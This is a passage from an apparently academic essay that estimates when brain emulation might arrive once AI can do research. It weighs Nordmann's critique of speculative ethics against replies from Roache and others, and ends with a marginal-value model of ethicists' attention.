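If engineers can give fast light microscopes enough resolution, scanning a human brain in one year would take 16,000 of them, and scanning it in two months would take 96,000. Manufacturers worldwide now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The microscopes are fairly simple machines, and AI could plan the factories, but someone would still have to produce all the lasers, lenses and cameras.

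A scan also captures only one moment, whereas a brain keeps changing as it learns. Most existing models avoid this problem by keeping the long-term strength of every synapse fixed, so they can't form lasting memories. To discover the rules of learning, researchers could grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, then preserve them and measure what had changed. Neurons take one to three months to mature, and each can be measured only once because the measurement destroys it. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed, but a million might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion.

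Simulating the molecules inside a neuron could replace some of these experiments, but it is still very slow. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues needed about ten days on one node of a supercomputer to simulate ten seconds of a single chemical pathway in a dendritic spine, the small bump on a neuron where a synapse sits. Learning involves many such pathways and goes on for hours. Advanced AI could help greatly here, because a better algorithm speeds up every simulation, whereas experiments still have to wait for cells to grow.

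Finally, researchers have to test whether the emulation works. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later realizes it should have stained for another protein can't scan that brain again. A careful team would scan, emulate and test at least one whole mouse, and probably several, before attempting a human brain. Mistakes in the rules of learning would be the hardest to catch. Sedatives and lost sleep disrupt memory formation in people who otherwise seem much the same. Likewise, an emulation with slightly wrong rules might behave normally for an hour but become a different person over weeks.

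### Six months or many years

If AI able to do all the intellectual work existed today, a very optimistic schedule might take six months: two for growing and measuring neurons, two for emulating a mouse and two for scanning a human brain. Simulation would have to replace much of the laboratory work, funders would have to spend around $10 billion, and factories would have to make the 96,000 microscopes before the human scan. Everything would also have to work the first time. If each failed mouse emulation adds two months, four failures would stretch the schedule to 14 months. So more than a year is a better guess than six months, even for people who expect AI to be extraordinarily capable.

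Amodei's estimates suggest a longer wait. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years, but he is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years into one. The median neuroscientist puts human emulation about a century away, so building one within a year of powerful AI would require the compression he doubts. He believes uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but will probably take longer than those five to ten years.

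Schons accepts that AI will greatly speed up parts of the work but doubts that the gains "will multiply across a pipeline with dozens of sequential dependencies". His point is easiest to see in a formula. Let *b* be the share of a project's time that goes on steps AI can't shorten, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes everything else. Then:

*time with AI = time without AI × (b + (1 − b)/s)*

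Schons puts the first human emulation about 22 years away. If a third of that time is spent waiting on physical steps and AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 8.8 years (22 × (1/3 + 2/30)). Infinitely fast AI would save only another year and a half. Even then, the project could finish within one year only if the physical steps made up less than 5 percent of the original 22 years.

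Nobody has measured that share, and it depends partly on money. A project that needed ten years to scan a brain with 1,600 microscopes could finish in one if it could buy ten times as many. Much of what slows the field today is likewise a lack of money rather than a physical limit, which favours the shorter estimates.

Schons's argument about failure is stronger. If a project has 30 steps and each is 95 percent likely to work the first time, the chance that all of them do is about one in five. He adds that much of the skill is tacit and takes years of hands-on training, and that an accurate model might turn out to need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. A delay of several years therefore seems more likely than one of several months, though it would be odd if such capable AI saved almost no time.

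### When the clock might start

The delay begins only when AI can do the research, and forecasts of that date vary by almost a century. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) expect that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire staff of AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026) puts the chance of the automated AI researcher in 2027 a little below half. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

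Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious, giving a median date of 2040 for full automation in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). The main disagreement is over a feedback loop in which AI finds ways to make better AI from the same stock of chips, and the better AI does the same. Erdil thinks there is only a 10 to 20 percent chance of a large acceleration of this kind in the next three years.

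*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers that gave later dates. In 2023, the median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't expect the full automation of labour until 2116. The date for full automation had been 2164 a year earlier. It is later than the date for outperforming people partly because employers also have to adopt the machines.

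That survey predates the mathematical results that changed Patel's mind, so it deserves less weight than its size suggests. The early forecasts are also unstable. In August 2026 the most bullish member of Lifland's group gave even odds of an automated AI researcher before 2029, and three months later the whole group thought 2027 likely, mainly because of METR's report. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reader who uses AI at work every day objects that he sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. If that weakness persists, it will matter a good deal in laboratory work, where much of the skill comes from practice.

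The earliest dates are also for AI that excels at AI research, not for AI that can run a neuroscience programme. Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are more relevant to uploading.

### Adding the delay

The table adds three delays to those two dates. One year is close to the most optimistic schedule, ten years is the end of the period Amodei considers, and thirty years allows for the failures and surprises that Schons expects.

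| Delay after AI can do the research | AI ready in 2030 | AI ready in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2031 | 2041 |
| 10 years | 2040 | 2050 |
| 30 years | 2060 | 2070 |

All six dates are at least 55 years earlier than the neuroscientists' median of 2125. AI would make no difference to that median only if the delay lasted 95 years in the first column or 85 in the second. But someone who trusts the AI researchers' date of 2116 for full automation and adds a ten-year delay gets 2126, which gives them no reason to think the neuroscientists were too pessimistic.

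Human emulation is unlikely to come before such AI. Even Schons's optimistic date falls after 2040. Emulation might come first if AI progress stalled, or if governments halted it for decades while neuroscience continued. In either case, the older forecasts, which assume that humans do the research, would apply again.

The dates in the table are conditional estimates. They assume that emulation is possible, that the AI would help and that someone wants to pay for it. The assumption about payment is weaker than it used to be. A detailed human emulation might need around 20,000 of today's AI chips just to hold its synapses in memory. At $2 per chip per hour, running one person at roughly normal speed would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. An expert costs perhaps $200 an hour, and AI good enough to build an emulation could do most of the expert's work for less. Employers would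 then have no obvious reason to use the emulated workers Hanson has written about. AI could therefore make uploading much quicker to develop while removing the main commercial reason to develop it, though people who hope to survive death would still want it, and some of them are very rich.

### Is uploading nearer than neuroscientists think?

Anyone who accepts Patel's or Erdil's date has good reason to expect uploading earlier than the survey suggests, if it is possible at all. How much earlier is less clear, because some of the neuroscientists surveyed may have already allowed for AI in their answers.

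AI also doesn't affect whether uploading is possible. Faster research would show sooner whether it can be done, and if it can't, the 2125 forecast would have to be dropped.

A rough calculation can include both effects. Take Erdil's even odds of full automation by 2040, even odds that the delay afterwards is ten years or less, and the median neuroscientist's 40 percent chance that uploading from a preserved brain is possible:

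*0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1*

That is a 10 percent chance of uploading by 2050, if the three factors are independent and someone funds the work. The neuroscientists gave a 10 percent chance only by 2075. The middle factor is a guess, and halving it would halve the result. Still, the calculation shows how someone can be fairly sceptical about uploading and yet take seriously the possibility that it will arrive within 25 years. Such a person can still think uploading is probably decades away, but would need more than a survey of neuroscientists to support that claim.

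### Leaving the questions to AI

If advanced AI arrives before the first upload, the ethics of uploading can also seem less worth discussing. If that AI surpasses every human philosopher, people could ask it what they owe to uploads. If it instead escapes human control, people will owe uploads nothing, because they will have no power over how uploads are treated.

The possibility of losing control is a strong reason to work on AI safety, but it isn't a reason to ignore every other future. Someone who puts the chance of such a catastrophe at one in three still sees a two-in-three chance that humanity keeps control, and people may then have to decide how to treat uploads.

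AI's ability to answer the moral questions is less certain than its success in mathematics suggests. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence so far of AI asking powerful new questions, as opposed to proving things. No program can check a moral conclusion the way it can check a proof, so it would also be harder to train AI to reach correct moral conclusions, or to know when it had. Some of the questions also call for a decision. Even with excellent advice about who should own a dead person's scan, legislators would still have to choose a rule and voters would have to accept it.

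The gap between advanced AI and uploading also matters. If uploading comes thirty years after AI becomes a reliable adviser, there will be plenty of time to consult it, so waiting is sensible. If uploading comes one year after, legislators will have about a year to act on the advice, and many laws take longer than that to pass. Researchers would need some of the answers even sooner, because their first human emulations might be confused or in distress, and someone would have to decide whether to switch them off. People who expect very fast progress therefore have less reason than others to leave these questions until AI can help.

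### Questions that AI already raises

Some of the ethical questions about uploading also apply to AI systems that exist now, such as whether software can suffer, whether it is wrong to delete it, and how to count a thousand identical copies. Work on these questions isn't premature, even if no one ever uploads a mind.

Uploading and current AI share only some ethical questions, though. Current AI systems don't raise the questions of whether a person would survive the destruction of their brain, whether an upload should inherit that person's house, or what a customer must understand before agreeing to be scanned. Someone who thinks uploading is too remote to discuss can fully accept the case for studying the moral status of AI and still set these questions aside.

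Even the question of suffering may have different answers for chatbots and emulations. A chatbot's claim to be in pain is weak evidence that it is, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that accompany pain, which is much better evidence, at least for people who think those processes are what matter. Someone could consistently deny that chatbots feel anything and believe that an emulation does.

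Engineers might eventually build something between a brain emulation and an ordinary AI. Because emulations would be so expensive to run, a company could record how one responds and train an ordinary neural network to imitate it, much as companies already train small AI models to imitate large ones. The network might talk and decide like the original person without reproducing the workings of their brain. To capture how that person's beliefs and memories change, the company might first have to run the emulation through years of experience. A law that protected only the finished network would not protect the emulation during that process.

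## Whether ethics may reason from technologies that do not yet exist

Asking which laws should protect an emulation, decades before anyone can build one, is an example of what Alfred Nordmann calls speculative ethics. His 2007 paper "If and Then" is the main academic argument against it. If he is right, the sceptic hardly needs to estimate when uploading will arrive, because ethicists shouldn't start from breakthroughs that nobody has made.

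Nordmann was writing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules, and doesn't discuss uploading. He criticises people who debate unlimited lifespans, expanded mental powers and direct links between minds and machines as if these were already on their way. He comes closest to uploading when he mentions cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, and technologies meant to free people from their bodies. Applying his criticism to uploading therefore extends it, but the extension is natural because uploading also depends on major scientific breakthroughs and promises an escape from human limits.

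He complains that speculative ethicists reason badly, that they devote scarce ethical concern to incredible futures, and that some of their questions make no sense. The complaint about scarcity could be true even if their reasoning were perfect.

### From "if" to "now"

Nordmann calls the main error "foreshortening the conditional." A writer begins with "if this becomes possible," then drops the "if" and demands action now.

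Nordmann's clearest example is research into ageing. He thinks it is legitimate to ask whether withholding immortality would be murder if people could grant it. The foreshortened version accuses anyone who doubts that the research will succeed of being "complicit with murder". But nobody can withhold a treatment that doesn't exist, and doubting that research will work is different from refusing a dying person a cure. Nordmann doesn't show anyone making quite this accusation. He quotes the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, who sees no difference between saving lives through medicine and saving them by defeating ageing, but de Grey doesn't accuse doubters of anything in that remark.

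Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation*, uses letters to show where such arguments go wrong. In one of Nordmann's examples, *X* is a direct link between brains and machines, *Y* is the use of such links to read minds, and *A* is the resulting invasion of privacy. It is reasonable to say that *X* might lead to *Y*, and *Y* to *A*. The mistake is to treat *Y* as imminent and demand a remedy for *A*. Doing so also hides how quickly the odds shrink:

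*P(X, Y and A) = P(X) × P(Y given X) × P(A given X and Y)*

Foreshortening is a real fallacy, but people commit it only when they treat a hypothetical as a prediction. Engineers can work out which villages would flood if a dam broke without predicting that it will break. Likewise, a philosopher can argue that it would be wrong to delete an upload that could feel pain without claiming that anyone will ever build one. Laakasuo and his collaborators come closer to the fallacy when they argue that uploading might arrive "sooner or later" and so needs discussion well in advance. They keep the word "might", but they don't say how likely uploading is or how soon it might arrive, so a reader can't tell how much discussion it deserves.

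Nordmann also worries that ethical debate makes a prediction look more credible than it is. He cites a *Guardian* article that called brain implants for memory within thirty years "anything but" far-fetched because scientists and others were fiercely debating such scenarios. An ethicist who writes about uploading can unintentionally have the same effect, but can counter it by saying in a sentence or two how likely uploading is.

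### Plumbing, spectacles and uploads

Some defenders of enhancement argue that it is nothing new. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan describes farming, plumbing, clothes and transport as "attempts by us to transcend our nature". On this view, there is no more reason to object to enhancing people than to object to plumbing, and further enhancement is as sure to come as the earlier steps were.

Nordmann replies that Caplan has conflated two kinds of technology. Drains and railways make the world easier to manage but leave people's bodies as limited as before, and spectacles help weak eyes without strengthening them. Radical enhancement would remove those limits. He claims that all known technology merely helps limited people, though in a footnote he narrows this to technology "known to and understood by me". He is wise to narrow it, because the line is hard to draw. Nordmann groups vaccination with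 spectacles, yet a vaccine changes the body's defences for years.

Few writers on uploading depend on Caplan's argument. They usually discuss uploading because no earlier technology could produce a thousand copies of a person. Andregg's claim that uploading comes in degrees, and that a virtual fly is already some way along, is more open to criticism because it makes a distant achievement look like the next step in something already under way. But Nordmann's distinction gives no reason to ignore radical technologies. If one did arrive, people would need to think harder about it than about a more ordinary one.

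### Who has to prove what

According to Nordmann, anyone who wants action on global warming has to show that the threat is real, but enthusiasts for enhancement try to reverse this burden of proof. He accuses the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord of requiring people who won't prepare for an unknowable future to prove that they aren't biased. He compares this to creationists' demand that their doctrine be taught unless biologists can prove evolution beyond all doubt.

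Bostrom and Ord (2006) begin *The Reversal Test* with the words "Suppose that we develop" a safe and affordable way to raise intelligence, and then ask whether using it would have good consequences overall. They suspect that many people who say no have a status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. In one experiment they cite, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. In each group, about 60 percent chose the combination they already had, and only about 6 percent chose what the other group had.

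Bostrom and Ord's test for this bias applies to anyone who thinks that raising some quantity, such as intelligence, would be bad overall. If they think lowering it would be bad too, they should explain why no change in it could improve matters. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes explain this. Evolution has probably kept the heart about the right size for the body, and the United States might reasonably keep its old units of measurement because switching would cost so much.

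So the burden concerns whether a change would be good, and nobody has to accept that the technology is coming. Nordmann still has a point about their conclusions that the case for developing genetic enhancements is much stronger than people realise, and that there might be strong reason to develop them as soon as possible. Anyone asked to support that research can fairly ask for evidence that it would work.

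The test is also little help to advocates of uploading. It works best for small changes in a quantity that can go up or down, but uploading replaces a brain all at once. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof. An advocate could apply the test to length of life by asking why eighty years should be better than both seventy and ninety. That might show that longer lives are better, but not that an upload would be the same person living longer.

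Nordmann makes a related charge against Bostrom's writing on artificial intelligence. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, and again in the 2006 essay that Nordmann quotes, Bostrom wrote that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Nordmann reads this as inferring "the odds are equal" from "nobody can be sure".

Two assumptions can both be unwarranted without being equally likely. If the evidence supports a 10 percent chance of rain, nobody should assume that it will rain or that it won't, but dry weather is still more likely. Bostrom's full argument also relies on more than uncertainty. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, he argues that the scenario of machines outsmarting people within fifty years deserves serious attention because it has a substantial probability and its effects would be immense. Critics can dispute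 that probability, and Bostrom has accepted the burden of defending it.

Nordmann is right about claims that have no evidence. The possibility that aliens will deliver an uploading machine next year deserves no preparation, even though nobody can rule it out, because nothing favours it over countless other stories. Uploading has some evidence, though it is thin. Researchers have mapped the brain of a fly, and synapses in dead tissue retain some signs of how they worked in life. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 were judging evidence of this kind. A low probability based on evidence can justify modest preparation if the stakes are high enough.

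In 2007 Nordmann wrote that the prospect of intelligent machines within fifty years "remains incredible". Nineteen years later AI companies use AI to do part of their own research, and people who had ignored the subject on his advice would have lost most of their time to prepare. His doubts about molecular manufacturing, in which machines would assemble goods molecule by molecule, have held up much better. Some enthusiasts expected it within 20 to 50 years, but it still looks remote. If each forecast had a moderate chance of coming true, one should expect a mixed record like this, which is a reason not to dismiss all of them together.

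### What physics allows and what people can build

Nordmann also accuses enthusiasts of confusing physical possibility (anything the laws of nature allow) with technical possibility (what people can build). One example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible conversations. Such a table is easy to define but would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. In *Against nanoethics*, a blog post by a colleague from a European working group, Nordmann complains that he is "overtaxed" as a citizen if he must prepare for everything that physics permits. He wants scientists to say publicly what is feasible.

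Enthusiasts for uploading sometimes argue that people can copy brains because brains are physical objects. At best, this argument shows that the laws of nature permit a copy. Tracking every molecule in a brain may break no law of physics, but the computing it requires is out of reach for the foreseeable future. Talk of exponential growth can hide this gap between what physics permits and what people can do. In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) objects to the way such talk overcomes people's disbelief.

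But the distinction is a reason to investigate uploading, and people have done so since Nordmann wrote. Sandberg and Bostrom published their roadmap in 2008, and Zanichelli and colleagues have since worked out how many microscopes a human brain scan would need. Tools also improve. Nobody in 1986 could have traced the neurons of a whole fly brain in a reasonable time, but a large team had done it by 2024. If uploading is infeasible with today's tools, it therefore follows only that it isn't imminent.

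### Judging people unlike ourselves

Nordmann's deepest objection is that ethicists have no sound standard for judging a transformed future, such as a society of radically enhanced people. They could measure it against a fixed human nature, but human nature has changed through history. They could use present values, but the people in that society would have different ones. Ethicists who insisted they knew better than those people would be paternalistic, and if they declined to judge, they would have no ethics to do. Nordmann's later paper, *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, adds that living with a new technology changes people's values, so they will see it differently from those who only imagine it.

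He also thinks we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are. People can wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould, because practice is a familiar way of improving. But nobody can say whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi. So enthusiasts, he says, treat a person as a machine with separate features and ask for more of each, such as a longer life or a faster mind.

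This criticism applies less to uploading than to enhancement. Uploading aims to preserve a person's memories and character, so the first person uploaded would have grown up in an ordinary body and would share the values of their contemporaries. Those contemporaries could judge fairly well whether a company should be allowed to own that person. Such judgments become harder further into the future. A society in which most people had been uploads for three centuries might have ideas about death or privacy that nobody today could understand, so detailed rules written for it now would probably be worthless.

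Some judgments also need little insight into strange lives. If an emulation can suffer, its suffering is a reason not to run it carelessly, whatever it later comes to think about art or marriage. Nordmann could rightly reply that nobody knows what suffering would be for such a being, but this is uncertainty about a particular fact. People face the same uncertainty about octopuses without concluding that questions about their pain are meaningless.

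In a further reply, Bostrom and Ord argue that unforeseeable benefits should count in favour of a change. Children can't understand adult life, and growing up changes them profoundly, yet people don't think it bad for them to grow up. Bostrom and Ord also imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe couldn't have foreseen poetry or humour, and Nordmann might conclude that the debate would be pointless. Unforeseeable harms should count against a change too, so the example doesn't show that the tribe should have said yes, but it does show that someone facing such a choice can't avoid it by pointing out that the result is hard to imagine.

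Nordmann's objection is strongest when applied to a person deciding whether to be uploaded. Existing as software might be so unlike anything people have experienced that they couldn't know whether they would want it. But this bears directly on consent, which gives ethicists a good reason to examine what companies tell customers before a scan.

### Rising seas and present promises

Nordmann contrasts speculation with the way people have dealt with global warming. They first checked that the trend was real, then looked for ways to slow it, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs. He wrote in 2007 that nobody was calling for ethical debate about life in an underwater world. In a later paper, he explains the difference by separating two senses of "the future". Rising seas belong to the world as we know it, extended forward in time, whereas a machine that reads minds would belong to a different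 world that nobody can foresee.

The contrast usefully draws attention to whether a forecast extends something already happening or depends on something that has never happened. But neither of its examples holds up well today. People now do debate life after the seas have risen, and a treaty in force since 2024 allows up to 280 people a year to move to Australia from Tuvalu, a low-lying Pacific state. In 2025 researchers at Stanford reported that brain implants could pick up some of the words that paralysed people said silently to themselves. To protect their privacy, the team tested a system that decoded these words only after the person had thought of a password. This is far from reading thoughts in general, but engineers are now working on the privacy problem that Nordmann used as an example of baseless speculation.

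Nordmann wants ethicists to ask "why should we now accept this or that promise of a technological future?" rather than what the future will bring. This approach, which he calls vision assessment, would examine how credible the promise is, whether it solves a problem people actually have, and what it implies about the present. He also wants more attention given to technologies already in use, such as deep-brain electrodes that can relieve tremor or depression when switched on, and to sensors that quietly shape how people behave in public places. His later paper gives fracking as a warning, because experts who expected new inventions to determine the future of energy missed an old technique that was already spreading.

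By this standard uploading already deserves some attention. Companies take money from people who hope to have their preserved brains uploaded, and Eon Systems has announced an uploaded fly and plans a mouse. When Hayworth and the Carboncopies Foundation challenged Eon's announcement, they were in effect doing vision assessment. Nordmann adds that a scenario is worth examining if someone is now funding research based on it, and Eon's plans meet that condition. So even Nordmann, the leading critic of speculative ethics, does not support the strongest form of premise 2, that uploading deserves no ethical attention.

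### Thought experiments and anticipation

Nordmann accepts imagining impossible things. Philosophers have long learned from stories about evil demons and brains in vats without believing them, and he thinks asking what body and mind one would choose is an excellent way to explore what people value. Some defenders of speculation count such thought experiments as speculative ethics. Nordmann answers in his later paper that a thought experiment openly contradicts the facts, whereas speculative ethicists blur the boundary between the imagined and the real by using imagined cases to prepare for real effects.

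Much of the philosophy of uploading is therefore safe from his critique. Chalmers can ask whether a person would survive having their neurons replaced one by one, and the answer may improve our understanding of personal identity even if nobody ever replaces a neuron. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) draws on environmental ethics to argue more broadly that speculation can bring out values people might otherwise neglect, reframe familiar issues, and raise questions nobody would otherwise ask. For example, imagining a thousand copies of one voter shows that "one person, one vote" depends on people being unable to copy themselves.

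Urueña defends anticipation as a practical tool as well. He agrees that Nordmann has identified real dangers, but thinks his idea of anticipation is too narrow, because it covers only attempts to know what will happen. Urueña distinguishes four ways of using pictures of the future:

- Predictive anticipation tries to say what is likely to happen.
- Strategic anticipation chooses a future to reach or avoid and plans a route.
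- Exploratory anticipation compares several possible futures to reveal choices that people have now.
- Critical-hermeneutic anticipation examines other people's pictures of the future, including the assumptions and interests behind them.

Nordmann's objections apply mainly to prediction, and partly to strategy, which can also make one future seem fixed. He recommends the last kind, which he calls vision assessment. Other defenders have made much the same reply to him. Marianne Boenink, for instance, argues that good scenarios emphasise how open the future is and train people's judgment. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology.

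Part of the disagreement is about substance, though. The political scientist David Guston fears that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate its injustices. Nordmann replies that people can still imagine better worlds and work towards them, as long as they treat those worlds as proposals. In his view, treating a scenario as a possible future leaves people with little to do except brace for it or try to prevent it.

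That advice works well for deciding whether uploading would be desirable, but it is not enough for deciding when to act. A legislature with a crowded timetable needs to know whether uploads are more likely in 2050 or 2250, and a proposal without a date or a probability can't help it. Exploring several scenarios doesn't help much unless someone estimates roughly how likely each is. Ethicists who want to influence decisions therefore need forecasts, but they can use ranges and include the chance that uploading never happens.

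### One argument, written twice

The following argument about uploading commits Nordmann's fallacy:

1. If uploading becomes possible, it will save people whose brains someone has preserved.
2. About sixty million people die each year, and almost none of their brains are preserved.
3. Therefore, governments are letting some sixty million people a year die whom they could save.

The first premise is conditional, and the conclusion isn't. Like the accusation of murder in Nordmann's example, the conclusion treats an imagined rescue as one that is already available. The argument also conceals several further conditions. Here it is with every "if" in place:

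1. Preserving a brain today will save a life if hospitals can preserve it well enough, if scientists learn to make an emulation with its memories, if the emulation is the same person, and if someone takes the trouble to make it.
2. There is some probability, *p*, that all of this will happen.
3. Therefore, preserving someone's brain gives them a chance *p* of being saved, and governments should pay for it only if that chance is worth the cost.

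The neuroscientists gave a 40 percent chance that an ideally preserved animal brain could yield an emulation with the animal's memories. Suppose the same is true of people. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that there are even odds that hospitals can preserve brains that well, even odds that the emulation is the same person, and a one-in-five chance that anyone makes it. Then:

*p = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.02*

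Governments would then be denying each dying person a one-in-fifty chance of survival, which is a much less serious charge than letting them die. Someone who thinks an upload would only be a copy can set the third factor to zero, which removes the case for preservation as a way of saving lives. They can't be accused of complicity in murder for disagreeing about a number.

Nordmann's critique defeats the first version but not the second. His worry about judging future people hardly affects the second version either, since the patients are alive now and can say whether they want the chance. But the second version doesn't show that governments should pay for preservation. If preservation had a one in fifty chance of working, preserving sixty million brains a year would save 1.2 million people on average, but hospitals might save more by spending the money on patients they already know how to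 treat.

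## Whether ethical attention is too scarce to spend on uploading

Nordmann thinks that when ethicists spend time on one subject, they have less for others. He calls ethical concern "a scarce resource" that nobody should squander on incredible futures, especially when they distract people from developments already under way. An ethicist might write a careful paper on uploads, treating them as hypothetical throughout, and still neglect a more important subject.

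### The gap in nanoethics

In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science, and urged people to "mind the gap". Six years later the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. But in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argued that a new gap had opened, because most of this work was about devices that might never exist.

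Ethicists debated mind-reading machines but mostly overlooked the risk that deep-brain stimulation, which doctors already used, could alter patients' moods and even personalities. They also worried about tests that would reveal incurable diseases, although scientists often couldn't show that what such tests measured caused disease. Few looked at remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

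In a 2007 book on nanoethics, the editors suggested that it is better to raise irrelevant concerns than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores what else the same people could have done with their time.

They support the claim with these two examples and don't count the papers on each subject. The later debate over deep-brain stimulation also complicates their case. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, cites a 2018 paper meant to deflate the "bubble" of claims that the treatment changes personality. He adds that unwanted psychological changes seem to be rare in its current uses. The fashion for mind reading may have delayed work on implants, but deep-brain stimulation eventually got attention, perhaps too much, while ethicists went on discussing mind reading.

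The supply of ethical attention isn't fixed either. Nordmann and Rip themselves describe a "market" for nanoethics, in which ethicists responded to demand. The Human Genome Project had earlier set aside five percent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and without the project that money would probably not have gone to ethics. Still, whoever receives such money has to choose what to study, and work on one question leaves less time and money for others.

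### Roache's reply

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, sum up the main argument roughly as follows:

1. Some speculative possibilities could do great harm or great good.
2. People should work out which are harmful and which are beneficial, so that they can avoid the harms and pursue the benefits, and this requires ethical analysis.
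3. Therefore, people should give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

Roache argues that if ethicists considered only current and imminent problems, scientists would have no moral guidance about where to take their research, and ethicists could only deal with the results. The restriction would also rule out some of the most important ethical projects. Carbon capture and embryo selection began as speculative solutions to global warming and genetic disease, respectively. Someone had to ask whether such solutions would be good before anyone built them. Otherwise, scientists might have spent years on something morally unacceptable.

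Roache also argues that a low probability is not enough to exclude a subject. People search for a child trapped in a cave even when they will probably not find the child alive. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Bacteria that resist every antibiotic were not yet a problem, but it would have been foolish to wait until they were. Roache concludes that the argument about speculation is a distraction, and that ethicists and scientists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether it is present or future, likely or unlikely. She accepts that some possibilities are too improbable to be worth considering.

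King and colleagues dispute the examples. The lawsuit shows that the plaintiffs were afraid, but not that they were right to be. (Hansson points out that particles at least as energetic as the collider's constantly strike the Earth from space.) Resistant bacteria were already killing people, so an ethicist who considered only present problems would have studied them anyway. King and colleagues still accept the underlying point that it would be right to prepare for total resistance even if preparing brought no benefit today.

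They respond to the cave example by adding more caves. If children are lost in several caves and there are too few rescuers, the rescuers should start where they are most likely to succeed. That is sound advice when every cave holds one child. But if one cave holds a single child with a 90 percent chance of rescue, and another holds fifty children with a 10 percent chance that all are saved and a 90 percent chance that all are lost, the rescuers would save an average of five children by choosing the second cave and only 0.9 by choosing the first.

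King and colleagues also object that Roache's argument would oblige ethicists to evaluate every conceivable future. It wouldn't, because ethicists can discard most of them after a brief look, just as a funding committee rejects most proposals without commissioning a study of each.

Roache's reply is a good argument against a rule that would exclude unlikely subjects altogether, but it doesn't show that any particular unlikely subject deserves attention. Nordmann could accept her standard and answer that mind-reading devices do badly by it. The two would then disagree about how probable a technology is, how much is at stake and how much good an ethicist could do. Roache rightly warns that judgments of what is socially beneficial are prone to fads and prejudice, but estimates about remote technologies are at least as vulnerable, since decades may pass before anyone can correct them. King and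 colleagues, whose position is close to Roache's, would weigh remote possibilities against present problems, with an initial preference for the present ones.

### What one more ethicist would achieve

Someone can think that uploading deserves attention but already gets too much. Economists think about such cases at the margin, asking what one more person would add to each field rather than which field matters most overall.

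Suppose an ethicist can work on one of two problems. In the first, hospitals' bad decisions will wrong 100,000 unconscious patients over the coming decades. A thousand people already work on this, and doubling their number would prevent 5 percent of the wrongs. In the second, companies will mistreat a million uploads, but only if uploading arrives by 2050. Twenty people work on this, and doubling their number would prevent only 0.2 percent of the harm because they are working so early. The chance of uploading by 2050 is 10 percent, as in the rough calculation from Erdil's forecast. All the other figures are invented.

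Let *p* be the chance that the problem arises, *N* the number of people it would harm, *t* the share of the harm that a doubling of the work prevents, and *n* the number of people already working on it. If every doubling achieves as much as the last, then:

*people helped by one more ethicist = p × N × t × log₂((n + 1)/n)*

This gives about 7 for the hospital patients (1 × 100,000 × 0.05 × log₂(1001/1000)) and about 14 for the uploads (0.1 × 1,000,000 × 0.002 × log₂(21/20)). The table shows the effect of changing one of the figures for uploading.

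| Problem | People helped by one more ethicist |
|---|---|
| Unconscious patients | 7.2 |
| Uploading, with the figures above | 14.1 |
| Uploading, if its chance is 1 percent | 1.4 |
| Uploading, if doubling the work prevents 0.02 percent of the harm | 1.4 |
| Uploading, if 200 people already work on it | 1.4 |

The expected harm is the same for both problems, because a 10 percent chance of a million victims averages out to 100,000. Work on the hospital problem is 25 times as effective. Uploading ranks higher only because one-fiftieth as many people work on it. A tenfold error in any one of three uncertain numbers would reverse the ranking.

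Uploading would also lose its lead once about twenty more people had joined the field, because the next ethicist would then do as much good in either field. The best division of labour would be only about forty people on uploading and almost a thousand on the hospital patients.

The same reasoning makes it hard to get from scarcity to premise 2, that uploading deserves no attention at all. With a 1 percent chance of uploading, the right number of people to work on it would be four, not twenty. The fourth would still help about 8 people, more than that person could help in the hospital, while the fifth would help only about 6. The right number would be zero only if even the first person would achieve almost nothing, which might happen if nobody yet knows enough to make any progress.

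### Tiny chances and enormous stakes

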